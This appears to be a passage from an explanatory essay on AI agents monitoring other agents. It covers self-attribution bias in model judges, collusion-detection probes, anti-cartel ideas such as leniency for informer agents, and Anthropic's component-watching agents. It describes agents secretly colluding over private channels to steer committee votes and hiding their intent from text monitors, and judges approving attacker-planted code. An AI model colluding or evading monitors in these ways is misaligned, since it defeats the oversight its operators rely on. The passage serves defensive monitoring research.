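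Watchers may be similar partly because of what they have read. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from three families as judges of code and of actions taken with software tools. Each model judged an action either in a new conversation or in the one where it had just produced the action. The researchers measured accuracy by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random case of one kind above a random case of the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

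When models rated whether their own code worked, they scored 0.99 in a new conversation. The score fell to 0.92 when the request came as a follow-up and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the code in a single response. In another test, a model's bias toward its own work made it five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. More reasoning did not consistently help.

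Simply telling a model that it had written something did not cause the bias. An operator can therefore remedy much of it simply by giving the action to a watcher that has not seen the conversation that led to it. The bias also tends to be weaker when a model judges work by others, so a developer who tests a watcher on a fixed set of other models' actions may overestimate how well it will monitor its own actions.

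It is less clear how much an operator gains by using a different model as the monitor. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether AI judges favor text from their own model family. On text from a Qwen model, a larger Qwen model scored 0.605 on one test and 0.840 on another, while DeepSeek's model scored 0.615 and 0.857. The Qwen judge therefore had no advantage from reading text from its own family, and hardly any disadvantage.

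Those scores compare average accuracy, which is a poor guide to whether judges make the same mistakes. Two judges that are each right 85% of the time might fail on the same cases or on entirely different ones. An operator can measure the overlap by giving both watchers the same 10,000 harmless runs. If each wrongly flags 1% of them and their mistakes are independent, both should flag the same run about once. If their mistakes have a correlation of 10%, this should happen about 11 times. The result applies only to runs like those in the test, and an attacker may still find an input that misleads both models. Even so, the measurement is much better evidence of independence than knowing that different companies trained the models.

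### What collusion detectors respond to

Voting also fails if the agents secretly engage in *collusion*, which is cooperation that the operator does not want. Each of their messages may look harmless, so some researchers look inside the models with *probes*, small programs trained to recognize patterns in a model's internal activity. Published probes had separated colluding groups from honest ones almost perfectly, but Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* that much of this success came from how researchers had tested the probes.

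The main test simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed two options for four rounds and then voted. One option was fair, and in some committees one or more agents had secret instructions to steer the group toward the other option. When a committee had two or more of these agents, they also shared a private channel.

One pitfall was running the detector after the vote. In successful collusion, every colluder has by then voted for the unfair option, so a rule that only checked for such votes reached an AUROC of 0.990, but it detected nothing before the vote. For two language models that read the public discussion, AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.67 when they had to judge before the vote.

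Another pitfall was that in earlier tests every colluder had received instructions to collude and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instructions and refused. They also added honest coordinators, which had a private channel and used it for a legitimate purpose. They then rebuilt a published detector called AcMAS, which flags agents whose internal activity differs from normal:

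| Type of agent | Share that the detector flagged |
|---|---|
| Instructed to collude | 88% |
| Received the same instructions and refused | 85% |
| Honest coordinators | 76% |
| Ordinary committee members | 19% |

The detector responded to the special instructions and hardly at all to what the agents did with them. A system that shut down flagged agents would remove those that had resisted a corrupt request, which is a particularly harmful autoimmune failure. The NARCBench probe, another published method, did no better than chance at distinguishing colluders from refusers.

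Mohsin and Rahman trained a better probe by including refusers and honest coordinators among its negative examples. It caught 86% of attempted collusion before the vote, with a false-positive rate of 1%. When they removed the secret instructions from the text, the probe's AUROC for separating colluders from refusers dropped from 1.00 to 0.61, so it had still been relying mainly on those instructions. The edited text was also unlike the probe's training data, which may account for some of the drop.

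Such a detector is still useful because finding instructions to collude that the operator did not write is evidence of an attack, whether or not the agent obeys them. A live version caught 93% of attempts in the round when the instructions arrived, again with 1% false alarms. The right response would be to trace where the instructions came from, and an agent that refused them might be able to help.

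The remaining pitfall was comparing probes with monitors that read only the public discussion, without checking whether the discussion contained any evidence of collusion. Beating a text monitor on this test shows little about how good a probe is, because in 57% of the attempts no colluder argued for the unfair option before the vote. Even a program given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at the same false-positive rate.

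Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions and let each one join or refuse, to test whether a probe can detect the decision itself. A probe trained on these choices scored 0.73 with the instructions removed, so a model's internal activity contains some trace of its decision. As a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts with a 1% false alarm rate. If one group in 1,000 colluded, only about 4% of the probe's alarms would be real.

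In another experiment, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the models instead of giving them secret instructions. The probes identified these agents with an AUROC of 0.995, though they may have responded partly to other traces of the training. Most of the tests used one fairly small model, Qwen3-14B. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which operators who rent a model from another company usually lack.

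### Lessons from cartels

In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) group the methods regulators have long used against human collusion into penalties, rewards for informers, monitoring, market rules and governance, and propose counterparts for AI agents.

The proposal from Idowu and colleagues most relevant to peer reporting is leniency. They suggest that the first AI agent to report collusion and hand over the relevant logs could escape penalties, with smaller benefits for later reports. Companies that reveal a cartel can get similar treatment. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion for fixing prices, but one member, MAN, avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. When only the first member to confess gets full immunity, each has a reason to confess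 before the others do. Idowu and colleagues also suggest adding dedicated whistleblower agents.

A company confesses because it wants to keep its money, but an AI agent will respond to a reward for confessing only if its training or instructions make it value that reward. The method therefore fits agents that learn from rewards better than language models that follow instructions. Rewarding reports also encourages false ones, so a report should come with logs that someone can check.

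Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which penalties worked. Programs that set prices learned to keep them high without communicating, but a penalty for pricing above the market average reduced this collusion, nearly to zero when the penalty was large. But most misbehavior by AI agents is harder to measure than a price above the average. Idowu and colleagues warn that penalties can discourage useful cooperation, and that it may be impossible to work out which agent was responsible. Agents are also easy to copy or modify, so banning one may have little effect.

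Other human oversight practices don't rely on incentives. Regulators often screen automatically for suspicious patterns and then examine the flagged cases in depth, much as a fleet can run a detector that takes little compute and follow it with a second signal. Public agencies rotate inspectors so that they don't grow too close to the companies they oversee. An operator could similarly keep reassigning watchers, which might also limit the leniency that comes with a long shared history. When watchers vote, each could record its verdict before seeing the others', as in sealed bidding. This keeps one watcher's mistake from influencing the others' verdicts, though it can't make copies of one model independent.

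### One watcher for each component

Anthropic's engineers already use AI agents as local watchers, for a more modest purpose. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a new system for storing and combining the company's code. The old system had become a bottleneck because the number of code changes merged each day grew from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 by September.

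*Agentic Monitoring* (Congdon, 2026) quotes the post's short account of how the team monitors the new system. The engineers created Slack channels and, in each one, assigned a Claude agent to a single component, such as the cache or the queue of changes waiting to be merged. They call these agents "superfans." Each agent can read the system's metrics and logs, and its job is to "refresh charts and look for anything strange." The team kept its conventional alerts but found that the agents could detect subtler and less familiar problems.

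Detection here is distributed among the agents, while people control the response. Each agent watches a narrow part of the infrastructure, as a watcher on OpenAI's package server would have done, and reports to the engineers in a channel they can read. The agents do not judge other agents' intentions. Unlike a slow cache, an agent can explain away its faults or ask another agent for a favor, so success at monitoring infrastructure is little evidence that agents would monitor one another equally well. The infrastructure monitors might still notice some effects of misbehavior, such as unexpected traffic.

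Congdon, a software engineer, built a prototype for a related task, watching for faults after a change to a running system. An agent reads the code and writes a monitoring plan, which an ordinary program carries out. If a check fails, another agent investigates and can call in a person. Congdon found that this produced clearer signals at much lower cost than having an agent watch continuously. People can also read the plan to see what the system checks for, which was nearly impossible with LISYS's random detectors. Neither account gives a false-positive rate, so the evidence that these agents outperform ordinary alerts is the engineers' own experience.
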